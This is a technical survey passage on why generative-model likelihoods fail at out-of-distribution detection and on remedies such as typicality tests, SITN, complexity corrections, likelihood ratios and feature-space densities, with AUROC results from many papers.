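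Typicality tests do much worse on single images than on batches. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a continuous normalizing flow, which moves data to noise along smooth paths, on CIFAR-10. Against the house numbers in SVHN, the two-sided typicality test raised the AUROC from 0.105 for the plain likelihood to 0.790, and DoSE reached 0.802. Against celebrity portraits, the typicality test scored 0.421 and DoSE 0.432, both worse than guessing. The portraits' likelihoods cluster near the middle of CIFAR-10's range, so they look more typical than real CIFAR-10 photographs do. The typicality test can also do worse than the plain likelihood where the plain likelihood already worked. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell from 0.980 to 0.954.

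Even 0.790 overstates how useful the test would be as a monitor. CIFAR-10 contains some very plain pictures with constant backgrounds, which have extremely high likelihoods. These familiar images dominated the 150 with the highest typicality scores, so a monitor with a strict threshold would raise most of its alarms on familiar data.

### Strange inputs with ordinary scores

A vector whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 has a squared length of 3,072, so its log-density equals the average for the Gaussian's samples, and the typicality test gives it a perfect score. Yet a sample is practically certain not to look like it, because the chance that all of a sample's coordinates are even positive is 1 in 2^3072.

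A less artificial input can pass because its deviations cancel out. If half the coordinates have variance 0.25 and the other half 1.75, the average squared value is still 1, and using a large batch doesn't change that. On a game screen, the missing coin might raise the likelihood a little while an extra monster lowers it, so the total would look ordinary. Unlike Bishop's test, the two-sided test can react to a rise in likelihood, so it could flag the missing coin, but only if the rise takes the frame's likelihood outside the range for familiar frames.

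Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test can fail, however large the batch, when the typical set of the novel data lies inside the model's typical set. This can happen more easily when the model has higher entropy, because its typical set is larger. Designers train agents on many varied levels to make their policies robust, but the same variety gives the monitor more ways to miss novel data.

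Bergamin and colleagues supplement the typicality test with Rao's score test, which uses the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. They convert each statistic to a p-value using held-out data and combine the p-values as −2 Σ ln p_j. For a Gaussian with a learned mean, the score statistic is ‖x₁ + … + x_n‖², which averages nd for familiar data. A batch of 25 all-ones vectors gives 25 times that average, so the score test flags the batch even though the typicality test does not. But for a single vector the score statistic is also ‖x‖², so a single all-ones vector passes both tests.

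Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue against reducing each input to a single likelihood. They use probabilistic circuits, which are models built from sums and products of simple distributions that give exact probabilities for many subsets of the variables. The paper's test compares the average likelihoods at many points in the circuit with the values the model implies, so it could detect two changes that cancel out in the overall likelihood. It can also indicate which variables shifted. The test still needs a batch of inputs, and so far it works only for discrete variables.

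### Typical sets or bad estimates?

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* rejects the typical-set explanation altogether, partly because it considers the set arbitrary. In sequences of ones and zeros where each digit is 1 with probability 75%, the all-ones sequence is the most probable, but it lies outside the typical set, whose members have close to 75% ones. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-ones sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, since at length 100 the all-ones sequence is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore don't justify calling the all-ones sequence novel. An engineer might well suspect that it came from a stuck sensor, but that suspicion would come from knowing how sensors fail.

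The typical-set account also assumes that house numbers have a positive density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. If they did, no test could perfectly separate them from the photographs. But if house numbers never occur among such photographs, their true density is zero, and the high likelihood the model assigns them is an error.

The error can be tiny. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million inputs, and a model wrongly assigns 1% of the probability to 10,000 inputs that never occur. Each of those impossible inputs then has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly more than each real one. The model still generates real inputs 99% of the time, and its average log-likelihood on real data is only 0.01 nats below the best possible value, so neither its samples nor its test score would reveal the mistake.

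On this view, typicality scores can still be useful because they compensate for a known bias. If models wrongly give smooth images high likelihoods, the distance between an image's likelihood and the training average will separate smooth images from training images better than the likelihood itself. The explanation matters more for deciding what to improve. A perfect model of CoinRun's training levels would assign zero density to frames with a coin in mid-level, and Bishop's original score would flag every one. If a real model misses them, the cause is estimation error, which we can explain without redefining novelty.

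The paper also proves that no score for single inputs can beat guessing against every kind of novelty, even with perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution. A designer therefore always has to assume something about which novelties matter. To see how a score can fail, suppose each sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian is rotated about the centre until it lands on a diagonal line. The samples now form a line instead of a cloud, but each keeps its distance from the centre and therefore its density, so neither likelihood nor typicality scores can distinguish them from the originals.

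### Looking for structure in the noise

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, keep the intuition behind typicality but look for leftover patterns instead of an unusual total. Their test examines the errors that an autoregressive model makes in predicting each pixel value, scaled to unit variance. On familiar images, a good model leaves errors with no correlation between them, which statisticians call white noise. On an unfamiliar image, the errors still contain visible outlines, so errors at nearby positions are correlated. The test adds up the squared correlations ρ_l between errors l steps apart:

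Q = d Σ ρ_l²

With ten such separations, Q averages about 10 for white noise. In an image with 3,072 values, a correlation of 0.1 at one separation adds about 31 to Q. The researchers also describe a sequence that repeats every two steps and always has an average square of 1. The white-noise test immediately finds this repetition, which the typicality test can't detect.

On single images, with PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the white-noise test scored an AUROC of 0.97 against celebrity portraits and 0.83 against house numbers, compared with 0.77 and 0.69 for the two-sided likelihood test. With a model trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small and varied photographs, the white-noise test did worse than the two-sided test against house numbers, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.93.

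A white-noise test based on a simple linear model scored 0.95 at telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers, though such a model could hardly have learned what a frog or a truck looks like. Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks mostly measure differences in texture. They also tested CIFAR-10 against the CIFAR-100 categories that don't overlap with it, which show different things in the same style of photograph. There the linear version fell to 0.60 and the PixelCNN++ version to 0.58. A version that used the errors of a VAE scored higher, at 0.80 to 0.84.

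*The Signal in the Noise* develops this idea further with a method of the same name, SITN. A flow maps a familiar image to Gaussian noise whose coordinates are independent of one another. The 3,072 noise values from one image should therefore look like 3,072 separate draws from a bell curve, which gives the test a large sample even though M = 1. SITN checks two things:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the sorted values depart from a bell curve. The all-ones vector fails this check at once, and so does the half-spread data.
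- The power spectrum shows how strongly the values vary at each frequency. For white noise, the standard deviation of the spectrum equals its mean, and regular patterns push the ratio of the two above 1.

The method ranks each result against those for familiar images and uses the higher rank as the score. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, this score's AUROC was 0.946 against house numbers and 0.671 against portraits, compared with 0.790 and 0.421 for typicality. For a flow trained on portraits, the score's AUROC was 0.910 against CIFAR-10 and 0.986 against house numbers.

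The 0.671 is probably the more sobering figure, because Bomatter and colleagues shrank the portraits to the size of the CIFAR-10 images. An earlier detector based on a diffusion model scored 0.999 on this pair when its developers enlarged the smaller images, because it was detecting the resulting blur, but it scored 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones.

Across 19 kinds of image corruption, SITN averaged 0.85, typicality 0.69 and the plain likelihood 0.59. SITN's worst result was 0.60, for changes in contrast, where typicality scored 0.69 and the plain likelihood 0.19. That is discouraging for detecting the contrast fault that broke the CoinRun agent's skills, but photographs already vary a lot in contrast, so the same fault may be easier to spot in a game with a fixed palette.

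SITN also has trouble with large areas of constant colour. The flow leaves visible traces of them in the noise, so some familiar images with flat backgrounds get very high scores. Many game screens have such areas.

The designer can choose SITN's false alarm rate using familiar data alone, and the measured rates on CIFAR-10 closely matched the chosen ones. The mathematical guarantee is looser. For a chosen rate of 1%, with 10,000 calibration images and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the true rate is at most about 11%. It also assumes that the images are independent, but consecutive frames are correlated.

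Long windows of sensor readings seem to behave like images. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a flow on two-second recordings of electrical brain activity, each with 3,800 numbers across 19 channels. They then introduced faults into new recordings. The table shows the AUROC for some of these faults.

| Fault | Plain likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
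|---|---|---|---|
| Strong smoothing (frequencies above 15 Hz removed) | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Slight smoothing (above 45 Hz removed) | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.822 |
| Wrong sampling rate (125 Hz instead of 100 Hz) | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.947 |
| Slow activity removed (below 2 Hz) | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.604 |
| Two channels swapped | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.754 |

Smoothed recordings look more likely than normal ones, as smoothed images do. Typicality corrects this when the smoothing is strong, but its performance is close to chance on all the milder faults. SITN does better, and it works as an alarm for a severe sampling error (200 Hz). With the false alarm rate set to 1%, it rejected 1.5% of normal recordings and about 99.5% of faulty ones.

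The swapped channels are the fault most like a misplaced coin, since every signal is familiar and two are in the wrong place. SITN's 0.754 means that about one time in four, the detector gives a random normal recording a higher novelty score than a random faulty one.

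## Do complexity corrections and likelihood ratios fix it?

If an image gets a high likelihood partly because it is simple, we can try to measure how much of the likelihood comes from simplicity and subtract it. Several methods do this with a compressor or a second model. Others compare the model with a version of itself adjusted to the input, or with other copies trained separately.

### Subtracting the compressed size

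Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measure simplicity with an ordinary lossless image compressor. A generative model can also serve as a compressor, because an ideal code based on it would need −log₂ p(x) bits for an input x. The complexity-corrected score is the difference between the two lengths:

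S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here L(x) is the size of the compressed file in bits, and a high S indicates novelty.

Suppose a familiar frame takes 10,000 bits to encode under the flow and 11,000 bits when compressed, while a simple unfamiliar frame takes 6,000 bits under the flow and 5,000 when compressed. The plain log-likelihood is 4,000 bits higher for the unfamiliar frame. The corrected score, flow bits minus compressed bits, is −1,000 for the familiar frame and +1,000 for the unfamiliar one, so a threshold of zero flags only the unfamiliar frame.

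Zero is a natural threshold because the score is a likelihood ratio, which compares the density under a model of the training data with the density under a more general model. The compressor implies such a general model, p₀(x) = 2^(−L(x)), in which inputs with short files are probable. Substituting this into the score gives

S(x) = −log₂ [p(x) / p₀(x)]

If we consider the two models equally plausible beforehand, a score of +1,000 makes the general model 2^1000 times as probable as the trained one.

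The ratio also removes the entropy that distorts plain likelihoods. In Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's decomposition, the entropy of a dataset Q contributes the same amount whichever model does the scoring, so it cancels when we subtract one code length from the other. The average corrected score is then

D_KL(Q ‖ P) − D_KL(Q ‖ P₀)

where P is the trained model and P₀ the compressor's. The method therefore assumes that the compressor fits unfamiliar data better than the trained model does, and familiar data worse.

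For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the complexity correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 on SVHN house numbers and from 0.621 to 0.863 on celebrity portraits. A two-sided likelihood test, applied to the same images one at a time, scored 0.845 on the house numbers and 0.458 on the portraits. For a Glow model trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the corrected score reached an AUROC of 0.997.

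These results used FLIF, a modern compressor. With JPEG2000, the AUROC for clothing against digits dropped to 0.493, which is no better than guessing. A compressor that compresses digits poorly has a large divergence from them, which cancels the flow's own divergence in the formula above. Serrà and colleagues suggest using whichever compressor gives the shortest file, which was nearly always FLIF. This doesn't guarantee the best detection. With the CIFAR-10 model, JPEG2000 did better than FLIF on house numbers (0.974) and worse on portraits (0.701).

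*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the correction to diffusion models. In these models, input complexity strongly affects the terms of the likelihood bound from low-noise steps.

### A second model trained on damaged data

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) replace the compressor with a second generative model. They found that the likelihood of a bacterial DNA sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which can be the same in very different bacteria. In pictures of clothing and digits, the share of black pixels had a similar effect.

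They train the second model, which they call a background model, on damaged copies of the training data. Each pixel changes to a random value with probability μ, typically between 0.1 and 0.3. This destroys shapes but is meant to preserve crude statistics. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_b(x)

where p_b is the density under the background model, and a low value indicates novelty. The argument for it assumes that every pixel belongs either to the background or to the meaningful content, that the two parts are independent, and that both models fit the background equally well. The background terms then cancel and leave only the content.

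One of the paper's NeurIPS (2019) reviewers asked how well the independence assumption holds in practice and gave the example of darkening an image, which changes the background and the objects together. A contrast fault in an agent's camera would do the same.

With PixelCNN++, the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC for clothing against digits from 0.089 to 0.994, and for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.095 to 0.931. The gain was smaller on DNA, where the AUROC for telling known groups of bacteria from groups discovered after 2016 rose from 0.626 to 0.755. Among the clothing images, striped dresses and sandals with high straps got the lowest ratios, so a monitor would tend to raise false alarms on rare but familiar items.

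The method also needs tuning. Ren and colleagues chose the damage rate μ and the strength of a penalty on the background model's weights using novel data other than the final test set. They tuned on pictures of letters for the test on digits, and on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs for the test on house numbers. The settings matter a lot: AUROC on the letters ranged from 0.358 to 0.798 across those they tried.

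They also tuned the method without real novel data, using familiar images with 2% of their pixels changed as substitutes. The settings chosen this way scored 0.958 on digits, but in their tuning results the same settings scored 0.414 on letters. A designer with no letters to test on would not have discovered the lower score.

### Corrections that break working detectors

Correcting the likelihood can also ruin a detector on data where the plain likelihood worked well. Kim and Yoon compared several scores computed from the same flow, using PNG as the compressor and a fixed damage rate of 0.2 for the background model. The table gives each score's AUROC with Glow.

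| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Plain likelihood | Complexity-corrected | Likelihood ratio | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.081 | 0.872 | 0.848 | 0.874 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.527 | 0.108 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA portraits | 0.514 | 0.557 | 0.733 | 0.617 |
| CelebA portraits | CIFAR-10 | 0.741 | 0.756 | 0.515 | 0.934 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.736 | 0.860 | 0.962 | 0.796 |

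When the flow is trained on house numbers, the photographs are more complex than anything in training, and the flow correctly gives them a low likelihood. PNG also needs many bits to encode them, and subtracting those bits cancels most of the evidence that they are unfamiliar. With ResFlow, another type of flow, the complexity correction hardly changed the AUROC for this pair (0.991). But for a ResFlow trained on digits and tested on clothing, it lowered the AUROC from 0.979 to 0.341.

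The same problem is worse in VAEs. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, trained one on CIFAR-10 and tested it on random noise, which the plain likelihood detects perfectly. The score corrected with PNG had an AUROC of 0.032. Encoding noise takes the VAE only 1.86 bits per dimension more than encoding photographs, compared with 5.33 for Glow, and this gap is smaller than the difference in PNG size. The ratio against a background model failed on house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.265. Xiao et al. suggest that a VAE smooths out the individual pixels the ratio depends on.

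Osada and colleagues argue that adding complexity to the likelihood with a fixed weight is too crude. The last column of the table shows their alternative, which fits a mixture of Gaussians to two numbers for each familiar image: its density in the flow's noise space and its compressed size. An image counts as novel if its pair of numbers is improbable under that mixture, so simplicity alone no longer determines the result. This detected all the unfamiliar datasets they tested in their own experiments. It also avoids the worst failures in the table, but with ResFlow it scored 0.405 for CIFAR-10 against portraits.

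### How much would the model have to change?

Xiao and colleagues propose likelihood regret, a score designed for VAEs. A VAE's encoder turns an image into a guess about the hidden variables, and its decoder turns the hidden variables back into an image. To compute the regret, they keep the decoder fixed, optimise the guess for the one image in question, and measure how much the lower bound on its log-likelihood improves:

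LR(x) = L(x; θ*, τ̂(x)) − L(x; θ*, φ*)

L is now the lower bound, θ* the trained decoder, φ* the trained encoder and τ̂(x) the best guess for x. High regret indicates novelty, assuming the encoder already makes nearly optimal guesses for familiar images but not for unfamiliar ones.

The true log-likelihood depends only on the decoder, so it cancels in the subtraction. The regret therefore measures how much the optimisation reduces the mismatch between the guess and the correct answer, and a simple image gets no automatic advantage from its high likelihood.

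Likelihood regret reached an AUROC of 0.988 for clothing against digits and 0.875 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. It was weaker on portraits (0.714) and on scene photographs from LSUN (0.691), which Xiao and colleagues attribute to textures that resemble those in CIFAR-10. The method also depends on restricting what the optimisation can change. When Xiao and colleagues let it adjust the decoder too, the model could fit almost any image, and the AUROC on house numbers fell to 0.195. Computing the regret took just under 0.3 seconds per image. At that speed, scoring a full CoinRun level of 1,000 steps would take about five minutes.

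A cheaper way to estimate how much an input would change the model is to look at the gradient. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, compute a score for each layer l of a Glow model:

S_l(x) = log ‖∇_l log p(x)‖²

The gradient ∇_l is taken with respect to that layer's parameters, and a large gradient means a training step on x would change the layer a lot. The method fits a bell curve to each layer's scores on familiar images, then adds up how far a new input's scores depart from these curves.

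A partly trained flow often detects novelty better than a fully trained one. After 10 passes through the house-number dataset, a Glow model detected single CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.924 after 250 passes. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, stopping after 100 passes gave an AUROC of 0.865 instead of 0.819. A proposed explanation is that, when the training data are simple, further training makes the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

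Stopping early can also hurt. A model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.589 at detecting ImageNet photographs when partly trained and 0.700 when fully trained. A model trained on ImageNet scored 0.895 on house numbers after 40 passes and 0.999 at the end of training. The reported early stopping points range from 1 to 150 passes, and choosing one by its detection results requires examples already known to be novel. Even the better CIFAR-10 model scored only 0.541 on portraits. Montazeran and Köthe conclude that the method mainly responds to low-level features such as textures and curves.

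### Disagreement between models

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, train several generative models on the same data from different random starting points. Their score borrows its form from the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), a statistical correction for overfitting:

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)]

The average and variance are calculated across the separately trained models, and a low value indicates novelty. This assumes that the models' estimates are similar for familiar inputs and differ for unfamiliar ones.

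An ensemble of five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 raised the AUROC on house numbers from a single model's 0.075 to 1.000, and on portraits from 0.756 to 0.997. Five VAEs trained on clothing raised the AUROC on digits from 0.423 to 0.766. For detecting fraud in credit card transactions, the ensemble scored 0.947 and a single model scored 0.946.

A modest disagreement between models can reverse the ranking of house numbers and photographs, because the formula squares it. Nalisnick and colleagues measured a gap of about 2,290 nats between the two datasets. If the models agreed perfectly on photographs, a standard deviation of 48 nats on house numbers would close that gap, since 48² is about 2,300. Squaring also makes the score depend on the units. In bits per dimension, the gap is 1.075 and the same disagreement has a variance of only 0.0005, which is too small to close it.

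Choi and colleagues say the method should not work in theory. When they fitted an ensemble to samples from a Gaussian, WAIC was highest at the centre, just like the plain density, so WAIC shouldn't detect house numbers if they resemble that centre. When Ren and colleagues tried WAIC with five PixelCNN++ models, it scored 0.146 on house numbers and 0.221 on digits. The success with Glow seems to depend on how those particular models happened to disagree.

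### Adding noise to unfamiliar inputs

Kim and Yoon turn their noise experiments into a detector that changes the input instead of the score. A network pretrained on ImageNet measures how closely each input resembles the training images, and the detector adds more noise the weaker the resemblance:

x′ = x + ε, with ε ~ N(0, ((1 − λ)α)² I)

Here λ is the input's highest similarity to any training image, and α scales the noise. With α = 0.4, an input with λ = 1 gets no noise, while one with λ = 0.6 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.16. The flow then scores x′ in the usual way.

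With ResFlow, this method scored 0.992 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, 0.983 for CIFAR-10 against portraits and 0.921 for clothing against digits. The similarity λ alone scored higher on all three pairs, at 0.995, 0.989 and 0.945, so for these pairs a designer would do better to use the pretrained network without the flow.

To test whether the flow can contribute anything, the researchers replaced the real similarities with random values that were only moderately informative, with an AUROC of about 0.76. For a flow trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, the combined method then scored 0.816. That is better than the artificial similarity alone, but the flow's plain likelihood scores 0.997 on the same pair. The likelihood needed no correction there, so adding the noise made detection worse.

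### When familiar and novel inputs are equally complex

A complexity correction can't help when two inputs compress equally well, because it subtracts the same amount from both. CIFAR-100 photographs compress about as well as CIFAR-10 photographs, and the corrected score did much worse on them than on house numbers. Serrà and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.736 on CIFAR-100 with Glow. With PixelCNN++ they got 0.535, compared with 0.526 for the plain likelihood. The overlap between the two datasets may explain part of the poor result.

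The same difficulty arises when one object in a scene has moved. The familiar frame takes 10,000 bits to encode under the flow and 11,000 when compressed. If an object moves to an unusual place, the compressed size stays at about 11,000 bits, because the frame contains the same object and much the same background. If the encoding under the flow grows to 10,040 bits, the corrected score rises from −1,000 to −960, the same 40-bit increase as in the plain novelty score. The increase might be even smaller for a flow that predicts pixels from their neighbours. The ratio against a background model has a similar weakness, since an object from the training data, such as CoinRun's coin, may look just as familiar in its new position.

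The correction could still help indirectly, by removing some of the variation among familiar frames. If the cost under the flow and the compressed size vary equally, with standard deviation σ and correlation r, the corrected score has standard deviation

σ √(2(1 − r))

At r = 0.9, the corrected score has a standard deviation of 0.45σ, so a change of 40 bits is more than twice as large relative to the normal variation. At r = 0.5 there is no gain, and below that the correction adds variation. For models trained on CIFAR-10, Serrà and colleagues found absolute correlations of at least 0.9, but they measured them across twelve datasets that ranged from blank images to pure noise. The frames of one game differ far less in complexity, so the correlation among them could be much lower.

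The closest tests on images are discouraging. Kim and Yoon trained a flow on handwritten digits and applied their noise method to altered ones. It detected fog almost perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.703 for digits that had moved within the picture and 0.618 for rotated ones. They point out that moving or rotating a digit largely preserves its entropy. In tests by Choi and colleagues, WAIC separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly, but scored 0.504 when the same photographs were turned upside down. Turning a photograph upside down keeps its colours and textures and barely changes its compressed size. ODIN, which uses a classifier trained to recognise the objects, scored 0.842 on the same upside-down photographs.

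## Does it matter which representation the density is computed on?

An engineer can record a speed directly or as its logarithm, and a colour as amounts of red, green and blue or as hue, saturation and brightness. The choice doesn't change the information recorded, but it can change how a density score ranks the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh therefore argue that even an exact density doesn't determine which inputs are novel. Their argument applies to every plain likelihood computed from pixels, and also to the popular remedy of computing the density on features from a pretrained network.

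### One distribution, three sets of coordinates

The rule behind normalizing flows gives the new density when an invertible function f converts x into y = f(x). In one dimension, it is

p(y) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f squeezes them together.

Suppose a sensor gives readings x between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x, so high readings are more probable than low ones. One engineer records x, and another records y = x³. The slope of x³ is 3x², so the density of y is 2x/(3x²) = 2/(3x), which falls as x rises. Both engineers know the exact density of what they record, and both set a threshold that rejects the 5% of familiar readings with the lowest density. The first rejects readings with x below 0.224 and the second rejects those with x above 0.975, so they never reject the same reading.

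If someone records x² instead, the density is 2x/2x = 1 everywhere, and no reading looks more novel than any other. Le Lan and Dinh point out that such a flattening map exists under weak assumptions for data of any dimension. A typicality test also passes every input in the flattened coordinates. They also prove that one can nearly always produce a chosen ranking of inputs by stretching a single coordinate. Mapping the data to a fixed distribution such as a standard Gaussian doesn't help, because in two or more dimensions another map can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

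This can happen even when nobody has chosen the coordinates to produce it. In one of their examples, nearly all of 15,625 pixels are shades of black, and about one in a thousand is white. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the blacks are spread over a region of colour space a thousand times as large as the region for white, so both have a density of about 0.001. Under the exact density, the outlier is instead a dark grey that looks almost black, with a density of 0.0001.

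The argument assumes that the density is above zero everywhere. A perfect model of CoinRun's training levels would give a frame with a mid-level coin zero density in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that, in practice, deep generative models spread some probability over the whole input space, and that even slight Gaussian noise in the data would make the true density positive everywhere. A fitted model therefore gives the frame with the mid-level coin some small positive density, and whether that density is higher or lower than that of familiar frames depends on the coordinates.

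### What a plain density assumes

The ratio of two densities does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. If q is uniform over x, the ratio p/q is 2x. In the coordinate y = x³, it is 2/(3x) divided by 1/(3x²), which is again 2x. Likelihood ratios against a background model and complexity corrections both have this form. Both require the designer to choose the second density, which amounts to a guess about how novel inputs are distributed.

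A plain likelihood score also contains a guess about how novel inputs are distributed, because it equals the ratio against a density that is uniform in the chosen coordinates. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that thresholding the density gives the best possible AUROC if the novel inputs are uniform in those coordinates. In the sensor example, novelties spread evenly over x give an AUROC of 0.667 for the density of x and 0.333 for the density of x³. If they are spread evenly over x³ instead, the AUROCs are 0.4 and 0.6, respectively.

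The probability of a whole region also stays the same under a change of coordinates, but someone has to choose the regions. The choice of representation still matters for discrete data, even though they have probabilities instead of densities, because an engineer has to decide which inputs count as the same.

### Densities on learned features

If the choice of coordinates is an assumption about novelty, a designer can look for coordinates that make the assumption reasonable. In pixel space, a photograph can be far from a copy of itself shifted slightly to the left, yet close to an unrelated picture with similar colours. An encoder, a network already trained on many images, converts each picture into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers called features. Ideally, pictures with similar content are close together in this feature space.

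In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model on the features of familiar images. To score an image, they replace the model's random denoising steps with a deterministic path from the features to noise and add up the changes in volume along it, much as a normalizing flow does. This gives an accurate likelihood instead of a lower bound. When trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, their model showed the usual reversal, assigning higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, but the reversal disappeared when they used features from a network trained to classify CIFAR-10.

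Their main test used ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, as familiar data and four other image collections as novel data. With features from a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, the density had an average AUROC of 0.952 without class labels, compared with 0.929 for the best simpler label-free method. When the diffusion model also received the class that the encoder's classifier predicted, its AUROC rose to 0.964, slightly above the 0.962 achieved by the best of nine established methods that use the classifier's outputs or the labels. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the label-free version missed 23% of novel images on average and 40% in the hardest collection.

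The result also depends heavily on that one encoder. With each of the five other supervised encoders, the density scored 0.006 to 0.065 lower than the distance to nearby training examples. Among encoders trained without labels, the average AUROC was 0.932 with DINOv2 and 0.638 with MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of images. On photographs of plants and animals, the MAE features gave 0.414, which is below chance (0.5), so the reversal can also occur in feature space. Ding and colleagues observe that the choice of encoder matters more than the choice of detector.

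The same was true of microscope images of tissue, where images without tumours were familiar and images with tumours were novel. The density reached 0.894 on features from an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.613 on features from DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. The supervised encoders in the main test had an advantage that few monitors will share. All of them had been trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than the thousand familiar categories, so an image that was novel to the density model was not necessarily novel to the encoder.

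Järve and colleagues ran a similar test with less outside help. They took the ResNet-18 classifiers from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for novelty detection, and fitted a diffusion model to each one's features. The table compares the diffusion model's AUROC with those of a single Gaussian fitted to the same features and the best of six established detectors. Each cell gives the result for novel datasets that resemble the familiar one, then for more distant ones.

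| Familiar data | Diffusion density | Single Gaussian | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.91 / 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.94 |

For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the diffusion density scored 0.933, whereas flows trained on pixels had scored below 0.1. But on ImageNet-200 it scored close to chance and did worse than the single Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for that dataset. A good density estimate is therefore still necessary, even with good features.

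### Each encoder sees different shifts

An average over novel datasets can hide what a set of features leaves out. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, Bhuyan (2026) fitted the same kind of diffusion density to features from three encoders, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. CLIP was trained to match pictures with text, DINOv2 was trained on pictures alone, and ResNet-50 is an older classifier whose features carry a lot of texture. The table gives the AUROC on standardised features for three kinds of shift.

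| Encoder | House numbers | New categories (CIFAR-100) | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |

DINOv2 is the best of the three encoders at detecting new categories but barely detects corruption, because its training encourages features that stay the same when an image is blurred or noisy. This helps with recognising objects but makes DINOv2 a poor encoder for detecting a failing camera.

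Bhuyan combines the encoders by converting each score to a p-value and taking the smallest, so one strong alarm is enough. The combination reached at least 0.94 on all three shifts and on a fourth test with pictures of textures. Bhuyan proves that, at any given threshold, the combination detects at least as much as its best member, but it also raises more false alarms. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 1% with three independent encoders, each would need a false alarm rate of about 0.33%, and it would detect less at that rate than at 1%.

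The paper also offers a way to predict an encoder's blind spots without novel data, by blurring familiar images or adding noise to them and measuring how far the average log-likelihood falls. Ranking the six models tested (two per encoder) by this drop gave the same order as ranking them by how well they detected corrupted images. However, six models is a small sample, and the test covers only the kind of change that the designer chose to simulate.

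### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that popular detectors don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Much of their argument concerns detectors that flag an input when a classifier is unsure which label to choose. Such a detector can flag a familiar photograph because it shows two known objects, and can miss a dog that a network trained only on cars and trucks confidently labels as a truck. These objections don't apply to a density score, which ignores the classifier's confidence. At most, they apply to versions such as the one that feeds the predicted class to the diffusion model.

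Their objections to features do carry over. They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because nothing in the training had required the network to tell them apart. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which amounts to fitting a Gaussian to each class's features, scored 0.537. A more elaborate density model could hardly do much better, because the encoder had already discarded most of the difference between dogs and cats.

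To estimate how much information larger encoders discard, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, which no real detector could do. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of new categories. They call this error irreducible for any method based on features, which is a little too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

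Features can also include information that hinders detection. When the researchers used novel data to pick the most useful 32 to 256 directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector rose by more than 0.10 on average. But directions chosen for one novel dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them in advance. A density computed on features has the same problem, because it responds to every direction in which the features vary.

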